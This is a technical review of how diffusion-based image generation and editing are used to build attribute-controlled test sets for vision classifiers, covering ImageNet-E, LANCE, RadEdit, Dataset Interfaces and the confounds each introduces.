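# Text-to-image generation of attribute-controlled test sets for vision models

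## What these test sets are and how images are made from text

An attribute-controlled test set is a collection of images for checking whether a vision model still recognises an object when something else in the picture changes. The researcher keeps the object the same and chooses the value of one other property, such as the background or the material. Researchers used to get such pictures by staging photographs, searching the web or altering existing images. Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions, so researchers can instead specify the change in words, as in "a backpack in the wheat field".

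In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a bench in a swimming pool. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave "swimming trunks" as its top answer, although people easily recognise the bench. The pool is a nuisance attribute, meaning a property of the image that should not change the correct label. The team kept only images that several known models, including CLIP, got wrong.

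Anyone relying on such a set needs to know how far accuracy falls when the attribute changes and whether that fall predicts mistakes on real photographs. The second is harder to determine, because a generated image of a bench in a pool differs from a photograph of a bench on a lawn in more than the setting.

### What an accuracy score can hide

Most of this work builds on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. A classifier scores every class for each image, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class scores highest. ResNet-50, an older network still commonly used as a reference, reaches about 77%.

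Accuracy measures how often a model is right, not how it reaches its answers. Fish mostly appear in water, so a model may learn to recognise water instead of fish. If the test photographs come from the same sources as the training photographs, that model will still label most of the fish correctly. A spurious correlation is a link like this one between a label and a nuisance attribute, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

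Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how well models can classify photographs from the background alone. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish, and trained models on versions with the object removed. These models classified around 40–50% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The team also tried many backgrounds with each object to find the most misleading one. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard model predict the background's class. Unlike the training result, this is a worst-case figure.

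Texture can mislead a model in a similar way. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to put elephant skin on a cat. ResNet-50's top answer was Indian elephant. The team made 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture. Among answers that matched one or the other, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Many of the images were hard for everyone, and these percentages exclude answers that matched neither. ResNet-50 and three other networks had classified all the source pictures correctly, so ordinary accuracy on those pictures did not reveal the problem.

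### How CLIP classifies an image

ResNet-50 learned from labelled examples to choose from a fixed list of 1,000 answers, whereas CLIP has no fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A batch of N image–text pairs has N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. The batches were very large, with N = 32,768.

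To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and uses CLIP to encode the sentences and the image as vectors. The predicted class is the one whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector. The best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. Putting the class name in a full sentence added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 different wordings added another 3.5. The word "crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

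This design may explain why CLIP mistook a bench for swimming trunks. CLIP compresses the whole picture, including the water, into one vector, with no indication of which part is to be classified. The water could shift that vector closer to the sentence about trunks than to the one about a bench. This explanation is plausible, but a single image cannot confirm it.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

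Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it learns to remove noise from images and makes new ones by starting from pure noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the version that most later systems build on. Stable Diffusion has three parts.

1. **Adding noise.** Take a training image x₀ and some random noise ε, and mix them: xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. The number aₜ starts close to 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the step t runs from 1 to 1,000. At the first step the image looks untouched; at the last it is almost pure noise. This part follows a fixed schedule and involves no learning.
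2. **Predicting the noise.** Pick an image, a step and some noise at random, and give the network the mixture xₜ together with t. The network outputs its estimate of ε, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that went in. A network can only do this well if it has picked up what images usually look like.
3. **Removing the noise.** Start from pure noise at step 1,000. Subtract a scaled portion of the predicted noise, add back a little fresh noise, and go on to the next step down. After the last step an image remains that was never in the training set. A different starting noise gives a different image.

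Working on every pixel this way takes a lot of computation, and training the strongest early models took hundreds of GPU days. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained two networks, one to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and another to rebuild the image from that grid. In this method, which Stable Diffusion uses, the model adds and removes noise on the small grid, and the second network turns the finished grid into a picture.

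The prompt guides the network as it removes noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word. At several layers, the network uses cross-attention, which computes how relevant each vector is to each position in the image grid and gives that position a weighted mixture of the vectors. The network learns from captioned images to predict the noise, given both the noisy grid and the text. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) notes that Stable Diffusion typically uses CLIP's text encoder. This complicates testing because CLIP is also one of the most frequently tested classifiers, so a misunderstanding built into the shared encoder could affect both the generator and the classifier.

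One more setting controls how strongly the prompt pulls. Ho and Salimans introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), where a single network trains both with the condition and with a blank in its place. When making an image, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the two predictions combine as

ε = ε(blank) + λ · (ε(prompt) − ε(blank)).

According to *Generative Models* (2026), the model ignores the prompt when the guidance weight λ is 0 and follows it in the ordinary way when λ is 1. Above 1, the model also moves away from what it would have drawn without a prompt. Strong guidance gives clearer but less varied pictures, so a test set made this way may contain mostly tidy, typical views of each object, apart from the one attribute that the researcher changed.

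The prompt only influences each noise prediction, and no step checks the finished image against it. Even so, the image's label usually comes straight from the prompt. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because nobody has to label the images by hand, but it also leads to wrong labels. An image generated from "a bench in the swimming pool" is labeled "bench" even if no bench appears in it.

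### Generating a whole image or editing a photograph

Some test images are generated images, which a text-to-image model makes entirely from a written prompt. Others are edited photographs, which are real photographs in which a generative model has changed one part or attribute.

Generation is the more flexible of the two, since it can put any object in any setting. But the prompts "a bench" and "a bench in a swimming pool" will probably produce two different benches, perhaps at different angles and in different light. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a few words to a prompt can rearrange the whole scene, even when the starting noise is the same. An unintended difference that accompanies the intended one is called a confounding change. *CNS-Bench* also notes that Stable Diffusion's pictures differ enough from ImageNet's photographs to lower accuracy before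 any attribute changes. One remedy is textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from example photographs so that the generator reproduces their version of a class. Another is to compare accuracy on the test images with accuracy on a base set, which contains images made or chosen in the same way but without the attribute change.

Editing a photograph keeps much more of the image fixed. In one common method, a mask marks which pixels belong to the object. The model adds noise to the photograph, stopping partway, and then removes it. At every step, the software restores the object's original pixels, so only the surroundings change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *ImageNet-E* this way. Other editors follow a written instruction and need no mask, but they are more likely to change the object too. With either method, the unedited photographs serve as the base set. However, editing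 is limited to objects that somebody has photographed, and masks take work to draw.

### What the earlier test sets could not control

Controlling attributes in real photographs is laborious. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to photograph particular kinds of object at home, with the background, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random. The resulting test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds that overlap with ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

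It is hard to say what caused that drop. Three attributes vary at once, and Li and colleagues object that the photographs also come from a different source than ImageNet's, so nobody can tell whether the changed attributes or the changed source was responsible. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, also pointed out that the models had received whole scenes with several objects in view, when they should have received the object alone. According to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), isolating the object recovers about 30 points at best and still leaves a gap of at least 15, so as much as two-thirds of the drop may have come from showing the models whole scenes.

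ImageNet-A instead uses real photographs that a model misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues describe the method in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs, for example, and deleted every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the right class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. After the same filtering for other classes and some manual cleaning, the finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues for this approach because ordinary ImageNet test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and because the filter removes images that a model can classify using an easy spurious cue. But ImageNet-A does not control any attribute, so a photograph may be included because of its background,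 its lighting or a half-hidden wing. And because the filter removed about 89% of the dragonfly photographs, a low score on the rest does not measure how often a model fails on dragonflies in general.

ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings and embroidery. It is limited to what people have made and put online, and an embroidered dog has no matching photograph of the same dog in the same pose. Style therefore changes along with everything else the artist chose.

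Three further sets start from ImageNet photographs and alter them by computer, so every changed image has a known original. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and digital noise, at five strengths each. The control is excellent, but the changes are low-level and can't put an object in a new setting, such as a bench in a pool.

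Stylized-ImageNet, from Geirhos and colleagues, gives each photograph the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of stylised ones. The same network trained on stylised images reached 79.0% on them, so they still contain enough information to identify the class. However, style transfer repaints the object and its surroundings together, and the result looks like a painting rather than a real object with a changed attribute, such as a bench made of leather.

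In ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes from Xiao and colleagues, software cuts the object out of one photograph and pastes it onto the background of another. This comes closest to changing only the background, but the outlines are rough, and objects can end up floating or at the wrong size for the scene. Cut-outs are still useful as a control. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of how recognition declines with semantic distance, places objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to isolate what the object contributes.

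### The accuracy drop depends on the reference set

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on a base or reference set minus the accuracy on the changed set, in percentage points. A model can be more accurate than another on the changed set without having a smaller drop. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet models made far fewer errors than AlexNet, a network from 2012, on both clean and corrupted images, but the decline from clean to corrupted images had hardly improved.

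The choice of reference matters just as much. Xiao and colleagues report that ResNet-50 gets 76.3% of objects right when they sit on random backgrounds. The drop can be either of these:

- Against the original photographs: 96.2 − 76.3 = **19.9 points**.
- Against the same objects pasted onto other backgrounds from their own class: 82.3 − 76.3 = **6.0 points**.

Both subtractions are correct. The images in the second reference set were also cut and pasted, so the drop from that set mostly measures the effect of a background that no longer fits the class. The other 13.9 points are lost as soon as the objects are pasted onto any new background, even one of the right kind, and rough edges and misplaced objects probably account for much of that loss. The drop of only 1.3 points from ResNet-50's 77.6% on the full ImageNet test means very little, because choosing among 1,000 classes is much harder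 than choosing among nine.

Generated images make the problem worse because they differ from photographs in many ways that prompts don't specify. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy drops of up to 60 points relative to ImageNet photographs. These drops therefore combine the effects of changing the attribute, switching from photographs to generated images, and keeping only images that known models had already misclassified.

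## Editing one attribute of a real photograph

Editing a photograph makes these effects easier to separate, because the original and the edited version differ mainly in one attribute. For example, a tester can replace the grass with sand in a photograph of a dog and give both versions to the same classifier. The dog, its pose and the camera angle stay the same, so the original serves as a control for the edited version.

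Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Let b be the number of photographs that a classifier gets right before the edit and wrong after it, and c the number that it gets wrong before and right after. With n photographs,

accuracy drop = 100 · (b − c) / n.

Suppose a model is tested on n photographs before and after an edit, and the edit turns b correct answers wrong and c wrong answers correct. The other photographs cancel out, so accuracy drops by 100 · (b − c) / n points, with a standard error of 100 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. If n is 1,000, b is 100 and c is 20, the drop is 8 points and its standard error is about 1.1 points. If accuracy had instead fallen from 90% to 82% between two unrelated sets of 1,000 photographs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. If b and c are both 100, the drop is zero even though the edit has changed 200 answers.

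Editing can leave traces, such as smoothed fur or a seam around the object, and a classifier may react to those. To measure this effect, the researcher runs a no-change control, putting the photograph through the same editing steps but leaving the attribute alone. Any accuracy lost on these copies is due to the editing process. The copies make a stricter baseline than the untouched photographs because they carry some of the same traces as the test images.

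### How ImageNet-E edits a photograph

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-E from 4,352 animal photographs in 373 ImageNet classes. They applied ten edits and one no-change control to each photograph, producing 47,872 images. They used a diffusion model guided by a mathematical function instead of a written prompt.

Every edit needs a mask of the object, and the team took these masks from an existing collection. To shrink, move or rotate an animal, the software first removes it, and an inpainting network fills the hole with plausible background. The software then puts the transformed animal back. Pasting alone looks wrong, so the diffusion model blends the animal in by adding noise to the scene and then removing the noise, over 25 steps. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of two image sets differ, was 50.64 for pasting and 32.59 for blending, where lower means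 closer to real photographs.

For the backgrounds, Li and colleagues started from the idea that an object is easier to spot against a plain background than a busy one. They needed a measure of background complexity to guide the diffusion model. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and defined complexity as the sum of the amplitudes (strengths) of all the patterns. Counting only the fine patterns produced noisy backgrounds instead of richly textured ones.

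The model adds noise to the photograph and then removes it over 50 steps. Each step has three parts:

1. Estimate the finished picture from the noisy one, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ. This is the formula for adding noise, solved for the clean image.
2. Calculate which pixel changes would raise the complexity of that estimate, and shift the next version of the background in that direction. A weight λ sets the size of the shift. With λ = 20 the background becomes more complex, and with λ = −20 it becomes simpler.
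3. Add the matching amount of noise to the original object and combine the two, xₜ₋₁ = M · object + (1 − M) · background, where the mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

Because the two parts meet while both are still noisy, the remaining steps can smooth the join.

Two more edits change the background. One puts the animal on a background from another photograph. The other, adversarial guidance, replaces the complexity measure with a particular classifier's error, so the background changes in ways that make that classifier more likely to be wrong.

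### Which edits cost the most accuracy

The table gives accuracy drops, in percentage points, from Li and colleagues' results. The first column of numbers is an average over seven smaller networks, including ResNet-50, and the team calculated its headline figures of 9.23 and 18.34 the same way. The larger version of each network lost less accuracy on both of the edits those figures describe. ViT-B is a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The CLIP model in the table has the same network design but was not trained on those labels.

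| Edit | Seven networks | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.34 | 0.83 | 4.88 |
| Simpler background | 6.19 | 5.32 | 11.56 |
| More complex background | 9.23 | 8.43 | 15.28 |
| Background from another photograph | 11.86 | 10.98 | 20.09 |
| Adversarially guided background | 27.87 | 26.60 | 36.14 |
| Object as large as fits | 2.23 | 0.62 | 3.33 |
| Object at 10% of the image | 5.77 | 4.00 | 12.67 |
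| Object at 8% | 8.69 | 6.30 | 15.77 |
| Object at 5% | 18.34 | 14.51 | 25.31 |
| Object at 5% and moved | 22.60 | 18.82 | 28.87 |
| Object rotated | 18.79 | 14.95 | 21.57 |
| Average of the ten edits | 13.15 | 11.05 | 19.06 |

Simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy, by 6.19 points, so making the background busy instead of plain accounts for only about 3 points of the 9.23-point drop. Most of the rest seems to come from altering the background at all.

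Much of the 18.34-point drop from shrinking objects could reflect lost detail, because an object filling 5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, the input size of many classifiers, covers only about as many pixels as a 50 × 50 square. The moved objects start from the 5% versions, since a large animal leaves no room to move it, so moving them adds only about 4 points to that drop. The adversarially guided backgrounds are close to a worst case. They show that a background built to mislead one classifier also misleads others, but not how often such backgrounds occur.

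The drops also varied widely between classes. ResNet-50 lost 47 points on black widow spiders and far less on squirrel monkeys. Restricting the set to animals probably did not inflate the drops, since a larger version with 10,919 photographs in 919 classes gave average drops of 12.22 points for backgrounds and 22.21 for small objects.

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to fool it, increased a ResNet-50's average drop from 15.72 points to 18.99, and stronger perturbations in training led to larger drops. The adversarially trained model did lose less than the ordinary one on simpler backgrounds (4.75 points against 7.30). A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images lost 16.98 points on average, even though that training had improved its results on blur, fog and other corruptions, so resistance to one kind of change evidently does not carry over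 to another. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds, however, raised accuracy even on ordinary photographs.

### What the no-change control reveals

For the control, Li and colleagues set λ to 0, so the model adds noise and removes it without steering the background. Accuracy fell by amounts ranging from about 0.7 points for the strongest ordinary network in their main comparison to 4.88 points for CLIP. For most networks, this drop is small compared with the drops from the edits.

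The control matters more for comparing models. CLIP's average drop was 8 points larger than ViT-B's, and the team suggests that CLIP has lost some ability to handle unusual images. But CLIP also dropped 4 points more than ViT-B in the control, where nothing was edited. If the processing lowers each model's score by the same amount in every edit, subtracting that amount leaves a gap of about 4 points.

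That subtraction is still approximate. The control doesn't include steering, which may leave its own traces, or removing the object and filling the hole, so it probably gives a lower bound on the effect of editing.

Researchers can also use a no-change control to decide which models to test. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, without a generative model. As a check, Li also pasted 800 objects back onto their own surroundings and kept a classifier in the test only if its number of correct answers changed by 8 or fewer. Of the 20 classifiers set aside for testing, 14 passed on a fresh set of photographs. Those 14 had an accuracy of 50.3% when backgrounds were assigned to objects at random and 43.7% under the most misleading fixed assignment. The check measures only the net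 change in correct answers, so a classifier could pass even if many of its answers changed, as long as the changes cancelled out.

### LANCE: editing through the caption

ImageNet-E can make a background busier, but users cannot specify a particular background, such as a wheat field. Its masks also keep the object's pixels fixed, so it cannot change the object's material or the style of the whole picture. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) makes these kinds of edits by changing words in a caption.

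A captioning model first describes the photograph, for example as a hockey puck on a wooden table. A language model trained on about 600 example rewrites from GPT-3.5 then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style of image. The software discards a rewrite if the new wording is too close in meaning to the words it replaces, or so close to the correct label that the edit might change the label.

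Changing the photograph to match is harder. LANCE uses Stable Diffusion, which needs starting noise that will reproduce the original photograph. If the model adds no fresh noise as it runs, the same starting noise always gives the same picture, so the process can be run backwards from the photograph to find that noise. But when the model runs forwards again with strong guidance, small errors build up and the picture drifts away from the original.

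Null-text inversion corrects the drift. The method adjusts the vector for the blank prompt used in guidance, ∅ₖ, separately at each step k, to minimise

‖zₖ₋₁ − S(ẑₖ, ∅ₖ, c)‖².

Here zₖ₋₁ is the image grid recorded on the way backwards, and S is one denoising step from the current grid ẑₖ with caption c. After this the model reproduces the photograph closely. The model then runs again with the rewritten caption, while the software copies in attention maps from the original run. These maps record how the words relate to positions in the image. Copying them for more steps preserves more of the layout, but changing the background requires copying them for fewer. The software tries several settings and uses CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. It also drops any image that CLIP matches better to the old caption than to the new one.

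Prabhu and colleagues tested this on 15 ImageNet classes that models tend to recognise from their surroundings. Reconstructing the photographs without changing the caption changed top-1 accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With the rewritten captions, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. Background changes shifted the models' confidence most. In one case, ResNet-50 stopped recognising a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies.

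Three details weaken these figures:

- The drop compares the average over all edited images with the average over all originals. A photograph with several successful edits counts several times on one side and once on the other, so the pairing is not exact.
- CLIP helps to choose the images and is also one of the models under test.
- In a study with 15 people and 50 images, the original label was still plausible for 95% of the edited images. Wrong labels alone could therefore produce up to 5 points of the drop, although 50 images are too few for a firm estimate.

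In one example, a caption edit that turned a typewriter into a stapler also removed the space bar, which is an ImageNet class. Other edits made unrequested changes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports a similar problem with null-text inversion on faces, where making a person "old" added glasses under one description of the photograph but not under another.

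### When the edit changes the object too

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, tested whether LANCE preserves the object when it edits the background. They used LANCE to edit the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs, then hid the background in both the originals and the edited versions. If only the background had changed, accuracy should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 84.35% to 71.57%, or 12.8 points. With the background visible, accuracy fell by 12.3 points, so damage to the object could explain that entire drop.

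LANCE's own control, by contrast, gave a near-perfect result, perhaps because it keeps the caption the same, whereas a new caption affects the whole picture, including the object. An editor that reconstructs a photograph well may still alter other parts of it when changing one.

Malik and colleagues' own method combines written prompts with masks. One model outlines the object, another captions the photograph, and a version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting fills in a new background to fit the prompt. On 5,505 photographs in 582 classes, seven classifiers lost the following on average:

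- 2.4 points when the prompt only named the class;
- 6.1 points with a caption of the original photograph;
- 10.3 to 13.1 points with vivid colours in the background;
- 9.3 to 18.0 points with textured backgrounds.

The ranges come from different wordings of the prompt. "Textures in the background" gave the smallest texture drop and "distorted textures in the background" the largest. The team's main results use only the wordings that caused the largest drops for colour and for texture, so they overstate the effect of a typical wording.

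The prompt that only named the class unexpectedly raised CLIP's accuracy from 79.1% to 82.9%. The team suggests this happened because the generator encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. The class name may have led the generator to produce a background that CLIP associates with the class.

The choice of photographs also affects the drop. Malik and colleagues began with photographs that an ensemble of seven classifiers mostly got right, then tested the same seven classifiers. Starting accuracy was 98%, so an edit could correct very few errors, and even harmless processing would tend to lower the score. They also removed photographs in which the object did not stand out clearly. When they applied ImageNet-E's complex-background edit to 1,000 of the remaining photographs, ResNet-50 lost only 3.1 points, compared with 13.35 on ImageNet-E itself. Drops measured on different collections of photographs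 are therefore not directly comparable.

Comparing paired images can show what kind of mistakes a model makes as well as how many. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested object detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them, by pasting objects into other scenes without changing the objects' appearance. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by 90% to 227% while false detections fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors mostly overlooked the objects rather than mislabeling them.

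### Editors that follow instructions

Editors that follow an instruction, such as "put the dog on a beach", need neither a mask nor a caption of the original, so large sets take much less work to produce. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) found that replacing a background or changing a colour is among the easier tasks for them, and that consistency declines over several rounds of edits. For a paired test, starting every edit from the original photograph is therefore safer.

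But these editors still change things they should leave alone, so researchers have to check the results. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes using InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind, to change a person's apparent sex in face photographs. After filtering, human annotators voted on whether each remaining image had that attribute changed correctly and the others preserved. Images that pass such checks may be unusual, since they show the faces the editor handled well.

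Recent projects check their edits in several ways. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which uses the editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, software outlines the region that should change. It then measures differences in colour, edges and local structure, and accepts the edit only if there is enough change inside the outline and little outside it. This catches a second object that has moved, but not an unwanted change inside the outline, such as a new shape for an object that should only have changed colour. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), a model answers questions about facts that should be the same in both pictures, and people review the pairs that pass. Its edits change the correct label on purpose, but the same kind of question would work for a nuisance attribute.

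The no-change control also applies here. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instructed the editor Qwen-Image-Edit to preserve the picture's content, then mapped the differences that appeared anyway. This control may underestimate the unintended changes editing introduces, because an editor told to change nothing may alter less than it would during a real edit.

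*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) goes a step further and subtracts the control from the result:

reliance = error after a misleading edit − error after a matched edit that does not mislead.

In one test, the misleading edit pastes the name of an absent object onto the picture, and the matched edit pastes the name of an object that is there. Subtracting the matched edit's effect from the misleading edit's removes the effect of having a pasted word at all. For edits that erase an object but leave the things usually found with it, placebo edits had about a tenth of the effect of the real ones on two vision-language models.

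### Attributes that the generator has learned to link

Some unwanted changes come from the generator's training data. In one simple case, Panev found that changing the weather in generated aerial scenes from cloudy to sunny also altered the cars (*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, 2026). The problem is more serious if the editor has learned the correlation that the test is supposed to expose.

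*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case with chest X-rays. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest, by inserting a drain. Drains and collapsed lungs therefore often appear together in X-rays, and a classifier may learn to rely on the drain. To test this, the team wanted to remove the collapse from an X-ray but leave the drain. A classifier that relies on the drain would still report a collapsed lung.

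But the diffusion model had also learned that a collapsed lung and a drain go together, so removing the collapse could remove the drain as well. The flawed classifier would then correctly classify the lung as healthy and pass the test. This confounding change makes the measured drop in accuracy too small, whereas damage to an object makes it too large.

RadEdit uses two masks to deal with this. The prompt acts only inside an "edit" mask, and at every step the software restores the original content inside a "keep" mask, here the drain. The model can make small adjustments everywhere else so that the picture fits together. Images edited this way showed that some classifiers mistook drains for disease. Somebody must know about the correlation beforehand and mark both regions, and the method works only if the regions are mostly separate. Where a drain crosses the collapsed area, restoring the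 drain's pixels also restores part of the disease.

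## Generating whole images that match a photographic dataset

A generated image, unlike an edited photograph, has no original to compare it with. The prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass" specifies only the object and the background. The generator fills in everything else, including the kind of plate, what is on it, the camera angle and the lighting. If these details differ from those in the classifier's training photographs, accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the grass.

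### Plates in the grass

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used this prompt to generate images with Stable Diffusion, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 2% of them correctly. Taken at face value, that would mean the classifier almost never recognises a plate on grass.

However, plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly all empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. The team therefore used a different method, described below, to generate plates of food that resemble ImageNet's. ResNet-50 classified 90% of these correctly when the prompt named no setting and 75% when the prompt was for plates in the grass. When the team used the same method to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%.

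Grass therefore caused a drop of about 15 points, and emptiness a drop of about 84. The team also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass. These photographs also suggested that emptiness was the cause, but there were too few of them to confirm the size of either drop.

The 2% score revealed a real weakness, since people often photograph empty plates. But anyone who blamed the grass would probably have added pictures of plates on lawns to the training data, which would have helped little if those plates had food on them.

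Searching for existing pictures has the same problem. For "a photo of a plate with utensils", Bing also returned mostly empty plates. For unusual combinations of plate and setting, images retrieved from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, often lacked one or the other. Stable Diffusion's images of other classes may also differ from ImageNet's, showing a different subspecies of wolf, for example, or arch bridges with different columns.

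### Learning a new word for each class

Vendrow and colleagues dealt with these mismatches by teaching the generator a new word for each ImageNet class. They used textual inversion, a technique from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). It adds a made-up word to the text encoder's vocabulary and searches for the vector that best reproduces a set of example photographs:

1. Take a training photograph of the class, compress it into the small grid that Stable Diffusion works on, and add noise ε to get the noisy grid zₜ.
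2. Give the network this grid and the prompt "a photo of a S", where S is the new word, and let it estimate the noise.
3. Adjust the vector for S so that the estimate gets closer to ε. Everything else in the generator stays fixed.

In symbols, the vector for class c is

v_c = argmin over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, p(v))‖².

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, t is the noise step and p(v) is the encoded prompt containing the new word. The average runs over the photographs of the class, the steps and random draws of noise. Textual inversion reduces the same error as the generator's original training, but it adjusts only one vector instead of the network.

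The team ran 3,000 adjustment steps for each of the 1,000 classes. The learned words then work in ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a S_plate in the grass". The method also helps with classes that are hard to describe. For example, the generator might barely recognize "E-170", a class name in a collection of aircraft photographs, so the team started the search from the word "airplane" and used the photographs to refine it.

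Adding a new word does not change the generator, so it can still draw grass or snow, but the word can only steer it towards things it can already draw. DreamBooth instead retrains the whole generator on the examples. The retrained generator can reproduce them more closely, but the retraining may damage its existing abilities.

The team named the result ImageNet\* and used it to make a test set with 23 attribute changes:

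- **Settings:** grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks and snow.
- **Weather:** rain and fog.
- **Lighting:** bright sunlight, dusk, night and studio lighting.
- **Colours:** blue, green, red, yellow and orange.
- **Accompanying objects:** a person and a flower.
- **Styles:** oil painting, pencil sketch and embroidery.

CLIP filtered out images that did not seem to show the class or the attribute, and crowdworkers checked a sample for five of the changes.

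A learned word can also capture more than the object. Textual inversion learns from whole photographs, so the word for "plate" also produces food. If nearly all photographs of a fish show it in somebody's hands, the word for that fish may produce the hands too, even when the prompt asks for a beach. Matching a dataset means reproducing its common patterns, which is useful for isolating the effect of grass on an ImageNet classifier but less useful for estimating how that classifier would perform on the plates in an ordinary kitchen.

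### The gap before any attribute changes

Dünkel and colleagues measured how much the learned words help when the prompt asks for only the object. They generated 200 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes using the ordinary class name, and another 200 using the learned word. ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of the images made with class names and 74% of those made with learned words. Its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole is between 76% and 80%, depending on its training, so the images made with learned words were probably still a little harder to classify than photographs.

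They also compared the two sets with ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, a researcher runs both sets of images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers per image from one of its last layers, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. Each set then has a mean vector m and a covariance matrix C, which describes how the numbers vary together. The distance is

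FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average images and the second compares the variety around them. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0. The learned words lowered it from 33.8 to 27.1. FID is only a rough guide, because resizing or compressing the images can change it considerably, as *FLD+* (2024) points out, so values from different studies are not comparable.

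The size of the gap depends heavily on the wording of the prompts and the generator's settings. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs and tested it on several sets of Stable Diffusion images. It scored 80.8% on photographs and 68.5% on images generated from the dictionary descriptions of the classes. Some of the errors came from ambiguous words. ImageNet's "drake" is a duck, but Stable Diffusion drew the musician. ImageNet's "whiskey jug" is only one kind of whiskey jug, a clay jar with a distinctive label. Rewording 105 of the 1,000 descriptions raised accuracy to 72.2%.

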